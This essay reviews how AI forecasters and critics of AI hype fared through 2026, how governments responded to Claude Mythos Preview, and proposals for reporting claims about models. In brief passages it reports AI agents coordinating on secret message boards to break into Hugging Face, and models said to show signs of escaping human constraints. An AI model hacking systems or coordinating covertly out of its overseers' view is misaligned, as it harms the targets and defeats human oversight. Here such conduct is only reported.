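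Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That fairly describes its main argument, which remains unsettled because people disagree about what would count as AGI. But it leaves out the essay's suggestion that progress in reasoning was already slowing. That suggestion has held up poorly, since AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad three years later. His case for hybrids has held up better. The programs that check AI-written proofs follow explicit rules, as does the code that chatbots run to do arithmetic. But neural networks still write the proofs and the code, so this is only part of what he had in mind.

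Marcus has also made many smaller claims. Dave Goldblatt (2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 of them from Marcus's newsletter and score them against the evidence up to March 2026. Of the claims that could be checked, more were right than wrong, and his specific technical criticisms did best. That fits Bowman's advice to name the system and the fault. But the scoring predates the year's main mathematical results, and a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, makes this point about its own record of 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. Someone could score well by predicting every year that nothing unusual would happen, without telling readers anything useful.

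Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, will provide a cleaner test. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on, some of which ordinary people can do and some of which only exceptional people can. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Brundage would have to be about 91% sure of winning for those odds to be fair.

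In September 2026 Marcus said the number of tasks that AI had solved was "approximately zero". That looks harsh for at least one of them, turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, because AI systems were producing computer-checked proofs of major results that same autumn. Success at others, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, depends heavily on the judges.

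#### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon escapes human control. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He worked it out year by year, asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text could become a chatbot, the chatbot could write notes to itself before answering, and several models could work together. Developers took all of these steps at roughly the times he described. He also expected the United States to restrict chip sales to China, but two years later than it did.

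Kokotajlo's wrong predictions were mostly about society and industry. He expected a flood of AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political worlds, and new chip factories to open sooner than they did. He also thought developers would train AI agents on video games, but they mostly used mathematics, programming and research on the web. The propaganda forecast is a useful warning for critics of hype, because many of them shared it. Collier, who interviewed him about the scenario, notes that even relative sceptics about AI worried about misinformation, and that AI has affected public debate less than many people expected. Kokotajlo accepts that he was probably wrong about propaganda but thinks the effects are hard to measure.

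One successful scenario is limited evidence that its author has a reliable method. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers return to the account that proved accurate. Kokotajlo says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. He also wrote a story rather than a set of probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Still, his assumption that language models would keep improving gave him a much better picture of 2026 than the superforecasters had.

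### Ability, reliability and economic effect

Critics' forecasts have generally held up better on reliability and economic effect than on ability. These are separate questions, because a model that can do a task once may not do it reliably, and even a reliable model may have little effect on the economy.

The difference between ability and reliability can be large. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, but it solved only four of them consistently. Enthusiasts and sceptics could therefore both cite accurate figures from the same results.

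Reliability has improved quickly too. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. Todd reports that most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who had cited the first figure as evidence that AI was nowhere near doing professional work would have been badly out of date thirteen months later, though even the best model still fell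 short of the human standard on most projects.

#### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most developed argument that AI will affect the economy slowly comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy eventually. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slower process by which organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Businesses also have to be cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the full effects to take decades, even if the models improve rapidly.

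This argument does not depend on understating what the models can do, and high benchmark scores do not refute it. So far the broad economic evidence is consistent with it. Todd found no large effects on economic output or employment by October 2026, and Marcus cites disappointing official estimates of American productivity.

But those figures are little evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor over the people they disagree with, because Todd had also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had no growth from AI by 2026. The two sides differ about the years ahead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the share at the time of the report. A much higher share, together with a jump in productivity, would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will take decades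 to transform the economy.

Adoption has been somewhat faster than forecasters expected. Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Marcus has long argued that generative AI companies would struggle to make profits, whatever their revenue. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) reviews his warnings since August 2023 that the technology might turn out to be a financial dud. He had predicted that companies using similar methods would be forced into price wars, and he notes that prices have fallen, competition has grown and profits are still scarce. He admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. He now thinks a bubble is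 bursting, and points to a 29% fall in Nvidia's share price over six months. He may be right, but investors can lose money on a technology that works extremely well if they overpaid or if competition forces companies to pass the gains on to customers.

Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research have also been too high. Todd says progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts. An earlier assessment discussed by the newsletter Second Thoughts put overall progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, but AI's boost to researchers at only 17% of the predicted level. Much of the 65% came from things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The scenario was also faster than Eli Lifland, one of its authors, expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, he gives the early 2030s as his median date for the full automation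 of programming.

### Was Claude Mythos overhyped?

New model announcements raise the same questions on a shorter timescale. In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their systems first. Some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several tests of hacking skill.

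Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of the ability to exploit known flaws, then compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

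The sceptics' comparison with GPT-5.5 was reasonable for the model they were discussing. Some early tests used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic released was stronger. Models were also already scoring near the maximum on several of the tests, and later, harder benchmarks showed a large difference.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already used other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, and the lead maintainer saw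 no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

Anthropic was therefore right about exploiting flaws, but its claim about finding them was unproven. The announcement described a real change in what attackers might soon be able to do, so dismissing it all as marketing would have been a mistake. But a reader who accepted all of it might have overlooked how much the older models could already find.

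### Scepticism about speed and scale

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) tries to describe a scepticism that fits this record. He calls it "responsible" because it accepts that AI is improving rapidly. A responsible sceptic does not call the models stochastic parrots, deny abilities they already have, or confidently predict that progress in deep learning is about to stall. Williams counts Narayanan, whom he had recently interviewed, as one of these sceptics.

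Sceptics doubt three predictions that Williams together calls the "superintelligence perspective". The first is that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, making progress much faster. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. The third is that such systems will then transform the world within years, whereas electricity and the internet took decades. Each prediction includes a direction of change, a speed and a scale. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale. For example, AI may take longer to speed up research than enthusiasts expect, but it is still likely to do so.

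One of his reasons for doubt is that very large and sudden changes are rare, so a prediction of the biggest change in history needs unusually strong evidence. Kokotajlo, in his interview with Collier, objects that people often misjudge which events are improbable, and that an economist applying the same rule two hundred years ago would have rejected most of what has happened since. Collier answers that in almost any period it would have been correct to predict that no industrial revolution was coming. Both points are sound, so settling the question takes more specific evidence. Williams cites METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI itself. That finding supports the first prediction more than the other two.

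Williams also thinks that enthusiasts have forecast ability better than many critics have, citing the 2.3% forecast as an example. But a good record on benchmarks may be weak evidence that someone is right about superintelligence. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on short-term questions over three years and how likely they thought a global catastrophe was by 2100.

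Williams does not claim that responsible scepticism is certainly correct. He knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence perspective, so he thinks societies deciding how to prepare should take seriously the possibility that it is right.

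## Whether understated claims leave policymakers unprepared

Bowman argued that governments would prepare badly for capable AI if researchers played down its abilities. For that to have happened, four things must be true:

1. Scholars understate what language models can do.
2. Journalists and political writers repeat what the scholars say.
3. Officials come to believe it.
4. Governments prepare less than they otherwise would have.

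Bowman quoted scholars who understated what language models can do, but they may not represent their field. In 2022, language researchers were almost evenly divided on whether text-only models could understand language.

### Deflationary views in political magazines

In *The left is missing out on AI*, a February 2026 essay in Transformer, Dan Kagan-Kans collects evidence that political writers repeat deflationary views of AI. He argues that left-wing intellectuals in America think they already know what AI can do because they have learned that language models only predict the next word. He quotes four magazines, as well as the science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow, who called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and a social media post with more than 70,000 likes that made the same point about ChatGPT.

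| Magazine | Claim | What it implies about ability |
|---|---|---|
| The Nation | AI knows things only as a calculator knows sums, so nobody can count on it to learn as a person would | Models will learn less well than people do |
| The New Republic | Chatbots predict the next word and cannot "think" or "understand" language | Nothing definite |
| The New York Review of Books | Chatbots rearrange pieces of earlier writing but "do not transcend them" | Models cannot produce anything new |
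| N+1 | Models process patterns and do not offer judgement | Models will do badly where a task needs judgement |
| N+1, autumn 2025 | Improvement is already slowing and "will stall" | Later models will be little better |

The last of these was a forecast, and it was wrong, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released much stronger models within weeks and progress has continued since. The New York Review's claim is hard to reconcile with the open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026, because no earlier text contained the solutions. The New Republic's sentence is easier to defend, since it is about what words such as "think" mean, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about what chatbots can do.

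Kagan-Kans traces these views mainly to Bender. He notes that the "stochastic parrots" paper has about 8,000 citations, and that magazines sometimes repeat its idea without naming the paper. In his account, Bender knows that she is making a philosophical claim about meaning, but people who hear it third-hand think it is about measured abilities. Bowman had made the same complaint about researchers who cited Bender and Koller.

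Two people he interviewed suggested why the left hears mostly from sceptics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, said that researchers who expect rapid progress have disproportionately moved to industry, partly because they need its computing power. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz said that peer review is so slow that academics' findings are out of date by the time they appear. The audits of published evaluations support Mowshowitz's point about delay. Neither gave figures on whether optimists have left universities.

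The quotations show that these magazines published deflationary views, but not how common those views were. Kagan-Kans chose the quotations to make his point and does not count the articles that took another view. He also says more widely read publications, including The New Yorker and The New York Times, were much more open-minded.

At least one of the four magazines, The Nation, has since published a very different article. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) appeared in September 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It describes how about 1,200 agents planned the attack together on secret message boards. Futrelle says the agents did not show superhuman intelligence but were well coordinated and extremely persistent, and he calls for aggressive regulation. Neither this article nor the earlier sentence about calculators establishes a magazine's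 policy, but the article suggests that events can change what writers say about AI faster than arguments about meaning do.

### The reply that the left is winning

The technology journalist Brian Merchant answered Kagan-Kans within days in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points out that Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, and that local coalitions have often blocked data centres. Laws to restrain AI have found majority support in New York, Colorado and California. When actors and screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios using AI to undermine their jobs, the public supported them. Merchant gives left-wing and liberal critics much of the credit, and suspects that people who call the left ignorant about AI want to change what the debate is about.

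Some election results fit his account. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, in the November 2025 elections Democrats won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI. Their AI policies may not have been the reason, since several promised to make technology companies pay more for data centres' electricity, which would appeal to anyone worried about electricity bills.

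Most of Merchant's examples do not depend on AI being weak. A screenwriter has more to fear from a model that writes good scripts than from one that writes bad ones. His examples therefore show that the left was active on AI even while its magazines dismissed the technology. But strikes and campaigns against data centres do little to prepare a country for AI that can break into computer systems, so they do not fully address Kagan-Kans's worry about very capable models.

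Catherine Bracy, who campaigns on technology policy at the progressive group TechEquity, mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. In *The Critics are Right*, she says that anyone on the left of AI policy has to admit that dismissive views are widespread there. Yet a large part of her movement prepared anyway. Her group leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organisations in California whose programme assumes that AI will have profound effects. She thinks the dismissive views weakened the movement's message, because campaigners cannot tell a compelling story about a technology they have called unimportant. She also thinks the left's gains in public opinion owe a lot to the AI industry's own bad behaviour.

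### What officials believe

Kagan-Kans concedes in Transformer that politicians left of centre take AI more seriously than left-wing intellectuals do, and he does not claim that politicians believed the magazines. His examples are the Biden administration in its last years and Senator Bernie Sanders, who has complained that Congress hardly discusses AI. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, told him the difference comes from meeting the public. The people who approach Bores are worried about what AI can do.

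Surveys also give little sign that officials think AI is trivial. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023. Across the two surveys, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 48% expected it to reduce jobs in their area, and 17% expected it to add jobs. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

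Officials became more worried about AI even as the phrase "stochastic parrot" was becoming popular. But Hatz and colleagues asked about AI's future effects rather than what models could already do, so an official could have given these answers while badly underestimating the latest system. Of the officials surveyed, 52% said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Officials who don't expect to make such decisions soon have a reason not to prepare, whatever scholars say about AI.

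Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that officials underestimate AI. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, they surveyed 111 American national security specialists between April and July 2026, of whom 87% had worked in government. In written answers, respondents overwhelmingly agreed that their community underestimates the pace of progress. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

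The respondents themselves did not underestimate it. Their median estimate for the arrival of something like AGI was 2032, close to the forecasts of people who study the question professionally. They were describing their colleagues, whose views they can be wrong about, as the language researchers were in 2022. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also recruited through professional networks, and warn that the sample may contain too many people who already consider AI important. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

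Respondents attributed the problem to culture, habit and a shortage of technical experts in government. Some complained that officials who cannot test AI themselves have to rely on the companies that sell it, and so cannot separate "promotional hype from technical reality". These respondents feared that officials would believe exaggerated claims. Both complaints can be right, because the same official may be slow to notice how fast models are improving and also buy a product that does not work.

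Lack of use is a simpler explanation for ignorance about AI in Congress. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) reported in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had never or rarely used AI. "Heavens no," said Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee. Senator Tim Kaine knew it mainly from automatic summaries of his emails, which he said were often wrong.

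These politicians saw risks in AI even though they did not use it. Representative Frank Pallone, who did not think he had ever used it, called it a "dangerous technology" and said that nobody needs to take heroin to know it should be regulated. He has a point about the need for rules, but a legislator who has never seen what an AI agent does will find it harder to decide what they should say. Otterbein and colleagues also found frequent users, including Representative Don Beyer, who took a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies.

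Officials may not hear much from scholars in any case. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. In the survey, 27% said AI itself informed their views on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. Roughly the same share said experts did, so academics who study language models probably reach few of these officials directly, though they may reach more through staff and the press.

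### The case that officials overestimate AI

In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Matthew Scherer describes the opposite problem. Scherer is a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which opposes corporate monopolies, and he published the essay in 2026 on the blog of the LPE Project, a network of scholars of law and political economy. He argues that American policymakers of all parties, including those who dislike the AI companies, now assume that AI will transform the economy. He calls those who dislike the companies critics of AI but not sceptics.

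His main example is Senator Sanders, who released a report in autumn 2025 warning that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs in ten years. Sanders's staff got the number mainly by asking ChatGPT to read federal job descriptions and estimate which occupations were most at risk. Sanders later published a video interview with Claude about privacy, and told the Senate that superintelligent AI might threaten humanity's existence.

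Scherer thinks these fears are misplaced for the following reasons:

- **Language models are unreliable by nature.** They produce text that is plausible, with no regard for whether it is true. He thinks that AI agents, which he describes as language models linked together or connected to other software, often repeat and amplify the errors.
- **AI is not replacing workers.** Automation cuts jobs by letting each worker produce more, and the national figures show no such gain from AI. Most companies see no return on their spending. Some blame AI for redundancies that they would have made anyway.
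- **The financial danger is real.** The eight most valuable American companies make up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500 share index, and all depend heavily on AI. Large technology companies were expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, and they were borrowing more of it.

On this view, officials are preparing for the wrong crisis. If they accept the industry's claim that transformation is imminent, they will debate policy on the industry's terms and do nothing about the debt.

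The case against mass job losses has some support from economists. In August 2026 Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, told Fortune (2026) that he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside programming, and that employment in customer service had barely changed. But Scherer's argument about reliability has the same weakness as the phrase "just autocomplete", because we cannot tell how often a model is wrong from how it works. He also cites a 2025 study in which AI slowed programmers down by 19%, but programmers had much better tools by 2026.

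Scherer's argument about the bubble is stronger, and it hardly depends on what the models can do. Many data centre loans fall due within a few years, so borrowers could default even if AI transforms the economy a decade later. Scherer accepts this when he writes that the risk of a crash is high even if AI proves transformative in the long run. He therefore didn't need to close by advising policymakers to call "bullshit on AI itself". A bank regulator needs to know who has lent how much and when the borrowers expect to earn it back.

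Kagan-Kans fears that people who expect a bubble to burst will see no need to do anything about AI. Scherer is a counterexample, since he wants governments to act on the bubble at once. His examples also count against the idea that scholars have persuaded politicians that AI is weak, since Sanders and his staff, if anything, trusted a chatbot too much.

### How governments responded to Claude Mythos Preview

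Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was an especially clear test of whether governments were prepared. They had to respond at once to a model with unusual hacking skills, though scholars had supposedly taught them to doubt that models could have such skills.

#### What was already in place

The United States had less AI oversight in place than two years earlier. Biden's administration had required AI companies to submit the results of their safety tests, and Trump rescinded the requirement on his first day in office in 2025. CIO Dive reports that he called it overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. The government's model-testing centre, CAISI, remained in place. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it also dated from the Biden years. OpenAI and Anthropic took part voluntarily.

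In Britain, the AI Security Institute was able to test Mythos Preview directly, but financial regulators had been concentrating on innovation and growth. On April 1, days before the announcement, the Bank of England replied to ministers who wanted a plan for enabling safe AI innovation in finance and yearly reports on how regulation had helped growth, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

#### What governments did next

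The first reaction was fast. In the week of the announcement, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the danger, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026). Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that two weeks later, an industry group convened by the Bank of England discussed the model and judged its own industry, British finance, to be "prepared".

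New rules took longer. In early May the Commerce Department added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its voluntary testing programme, as Claims Journal reports in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The White House also drafted an executive order under which developers would give the government their most powerful models up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, and signed a weaker version on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR compares the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order cut the early-access period to 30 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The framework is voluntary, as the law firm Skadden notes in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

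The European Union had no access to the model at first. According to PPC Land, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on June 1, nearly eight weeks after the announcement.

#### Why the American order was late and weak

The people involved mostly cited regulation and China as their reasons for opposing the first draft. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions as saying that the president "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

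He had also heard objections by telephone from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser until March, and from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop AI models. Fortune (2026) describes Sacks as an "accelerationist" who thinks the United States may be in a race with China for its survival. But OpenAI reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

People who think AI is weak would not give these reasons. Protecting a lead over China would be pointless if the technology did not work. The House Republican Policy Committee wrote in a paper on the order that advanced models can find unknown software flaws and exploit them with little human help. The party's policy staff accepted that the models had this ability, and the president still made the framework voluntary.

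The word "doomers" does suggest a different kind of deflation. According to Fortune (2025), Sacks had said in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because AI had not run out of control and the economy was adapting well. If he persuaded the White House that dangerous abilities were far off, a mistaken belief about AI delayed preparation. But the first reason he gave was vigorous competition among AI companies, which has nothing to do with whether models understand language. He was also an investor and promoter of the industry, so he is a poor example of academic scepticism reaching government.

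The timing also counts against blaming scholars. The American government introduced its reporting rule in 2023, when models were much weaker and sceptics had a better case. It dropped the rule in 2025, after an election, when models were far more capable. Even officials with perfect knowledge of earlier models would have been surprised by this model, because its hacking ability was well ahead of the trend.

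Policymakers who believe in a danger can still respond badly to it. The week after Trump signed the order, the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a publicly available relative of the Mythos models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the ban "chaotic". By then, officials had no doubt that such models were powerful, but they had not worked out what to do about them.

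The episode bears on a wider dispute about whether anyone needs to believe in a danger beforehand. The essayist Freddie DeBoer has argued that a real upheaval will not need people shouting "pay attention!" A columnist replies in The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics* that change may come as a flood, so it is a good idea to think in advance. The case of Mythos Preview partly supports both. Bank chiefs were at the Treasury within days, without needing prior warnings. But the order took eight weeks, and governments had those weeks only because Anthropic chose to hold the model back. If a company had released a similar model to everyone on the first day, governments would have had no time.

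### Later statements from Washington and Beijing

On September 14, 2026, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Some critics of hype say much the same about extinction, but there is no sign that his remark came from them. He had already opposed regulation in May for his own reasons, and in June he had signed an order that treated AI hacking as a real threat. The order is consistent with the remark, since someone can believe that AI could hack a bank and still think it will not kill everyone.

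His tone changed over the next two months. In October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave America far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported.

Public opinion is one plausible reason for the softer tone. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks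 seriously enough. Congressional elections followed in November. The summer's hacking incidents may also have had an effect. Trump's stated concern about China stayed the same throughout.

In China, official language about AI grew more alarmed. A November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that a very rapid increase in their abilities could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The essay cannot be a result of academics understating what models can do. It was about the global governance of AI, so it may partly reflect China's diplomatic aims, but it shows that a government can compete hard in AI and still publish warnings about it.

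### State laws passed while sceptics were prominent

California and New York passed laws on frontier models while deflationary views were common. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Legislators would have had little reason to write such rules if they thought language models were only good at imitating text.

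The laws show that deflationary views did not stop two large states from preparing, though the legislatures might have acted sooner or more strictly without those views. The most visible resistance to state AI laws has come from an AI company and the federal government rather than from critics of AI hype. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

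Colorado's law also complicates the charge that critics of AI hype leave policymakers unprepared. The law addresses discrimination by automated systems, one of the harms these critics have spent years documenting, so their work may have helped governments prepare for it. A critic could have left officials better prepared for biased software but worse prepared for capable hacking agents.

### What would show that scholars are to blame

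If understated claims had delayed preparation, there should be memos or hearing transcripts showing that officials turned down a testing programme or a budget request because experts had told them that the models could not do much. Such documents would be the most direct evidence, but they would have to predate the decision, because politicians who want to avoid regulation can quote an expert afterwards to justify a decision they made for other reasons.

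An experiment could test whether such claims can change decisions. Researchers could give several hundred legislative staff the same test results for a current model, and also give a random half of them a passage saying that the model only predicts text and understands nothing. Everyone would then divide an imaginary budget between AI security and other needs. Bowman's fear would be plausible if the staff who read the passage gave less to security, and much less plausible if they gave the same amount, although one passage is a weak substitute for years of reading such claims in magazines.

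Surveys would also need to ask officials about particular abilities and check the answers against test results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did something close to this with the 42 people who answered their cybersecurity questions, 92% of whom said that current AI agents could find software flaws on their own. Asking the members of Congress who have never used AI would reveal more. Researchers could then see whether those who underestimated the models had voted for less preparation than colleagues in the same party with similar ties to industry. They could also find out whether those members got their views from scholars, the press or a bad experience with AI, such as a poor summary of their email.

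A sudden event might still matter more than any of these influences. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, more than 70% said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change.

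## How to state claims about systems that keep changing

A claim about a language model can be accurate when somebody writes it and misleading a year later. Bowman proposes a rule for one common case, in which a researcher reports that a model failed a test. The researcher should make clear:

1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is significantly less capable than the best current systems in that field;
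3. whether somebody designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

The first two parts of the rule would have discouraged researchers from citing the 2017 reading-test failures as current. The third would have warned readers that Adversarial NLI kept only confirmed model errors. The rule would not stop papers from citing Bender and Koller's argument about meaning as a test result, because no model had failed a test there. Following the rule adds a sentence or two to a paper.

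### Whether successes need the same rule

Bowman deliberately asks less of people who report successes than of people who report failures. He accepts in a footnote that a similar rule for successes could help, but he expects new models to keep their predecessors' successes more often than their failures.

This is a good argument about how results age, but critics of hype mostly complain that a success was exaggerated from the start. Microsoft's claim of human parity in translation was misleading in 2018, even though later progress made it look more reasonable. Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release tests often overstate how useful a system will be. They cite a study in which an AI agent wrote working code that still needed significant human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

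Successes do not always carry over from one version of a system to another either. Lin notes that the later training that makes a model more helpful changes the same network that holds its knowledge and skills, so developers should check whether any abilities have got worse. A company can also test one model and run a cheaper one in its product.

Bowman's lighter rule for successes is reasonable for someone asking what the best models can do, but too light for an employer deciding what to buy. A matching rule would require a report of success to state which system succeeded and with what settings, whether customers get the same system, and whether anybody chose the test items or the reported attempts in a way that favoured it. Bowman thinks peer review already restrains overclaiming significantly, but company announcements are not peer reviewed.

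### A checklist for authors

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a longer set of rules for successes and failures alike. Their checklist, VERSIO-AI, has thirteen items in four groups.

| Group | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version; provider and means of access; dates of testing |
| Comparison | Why they chose this model over others in its family; whether the claim is about the best models, models in ordinary use or one particular tier; what they compared it with |
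| Settings | Reasoning mode; amount of reasoning; tools and search; surrounding software; prompts |
| Interpretation | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusion matches the evidence |

One proposal is that journals reject a paper without review if it doesn't state the exact version of the model, the kind of claim it is making or, for models that have one, the reasoning mode. The kind of claim would also have to fit the model. A paper that tested only GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, would fail if it claimed to describe the best AI available, but could pass if it claimed to describe models in ordinary use.

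Medicine has several sets of reporting rules for AI. CONSORT-AI covers clinical trials and SPIRIT-AI covers trial plans. TRIPOD-LLM covers prediction models, DECIDE-AI covers early tests of software that advises doctors, and STARD-AI covers diagnostic accuracy. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none of these applies to the most common kind of study, in which researchers try an existing language model on a practical task. VERSIO-AI would cover those studies, and researchers doing other kinds of studies could add its items to the rules they already follow. The gap may be smaller than Gringras and Salahshoor suggest, since TRIPOD-LLM's full title describes it as a guideline for "studies using large language models".

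The three essential items would take about two sentences. Testing a better model costs much more, and Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to pay for access. They warn that otherwise only a few well-funded laboratories with close ties to industry may be able to run good tests.

The paper acknowledges that its proposal is still inconsistent. Journals using its template would reject papers that omit the model version or the test date, but its own list of essentials leaves out the date. The date is worth requiring because companies change products such as ChatGPT without renaming them, and because readers need it to work out how far the model was behind the best ones at the time.

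### Labels for how current a claim is

In July 2026 Iacono proposed that authors also tell readers how quickly a conclusion is likely to go out of date. Much of this depends on grammar. "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024" will always be true if the test was sound, but "language models score 68%" may be false by the time anyone reads it. He distinguishes four kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | How quickly it is likely to age |
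|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | "AI cannot do this task" | Quickly, after a major new release |
| Behaviour of a product | How often it refuses requests, or what it costs | Quickly, when the company changes the product |
| Pattern of errors | How the wording of a prompt affects answers | Varies; the pattern may outlast the score |
| Effect on people or institutions | Whether students trust a chatbot | Often slowly, though the model still matters |

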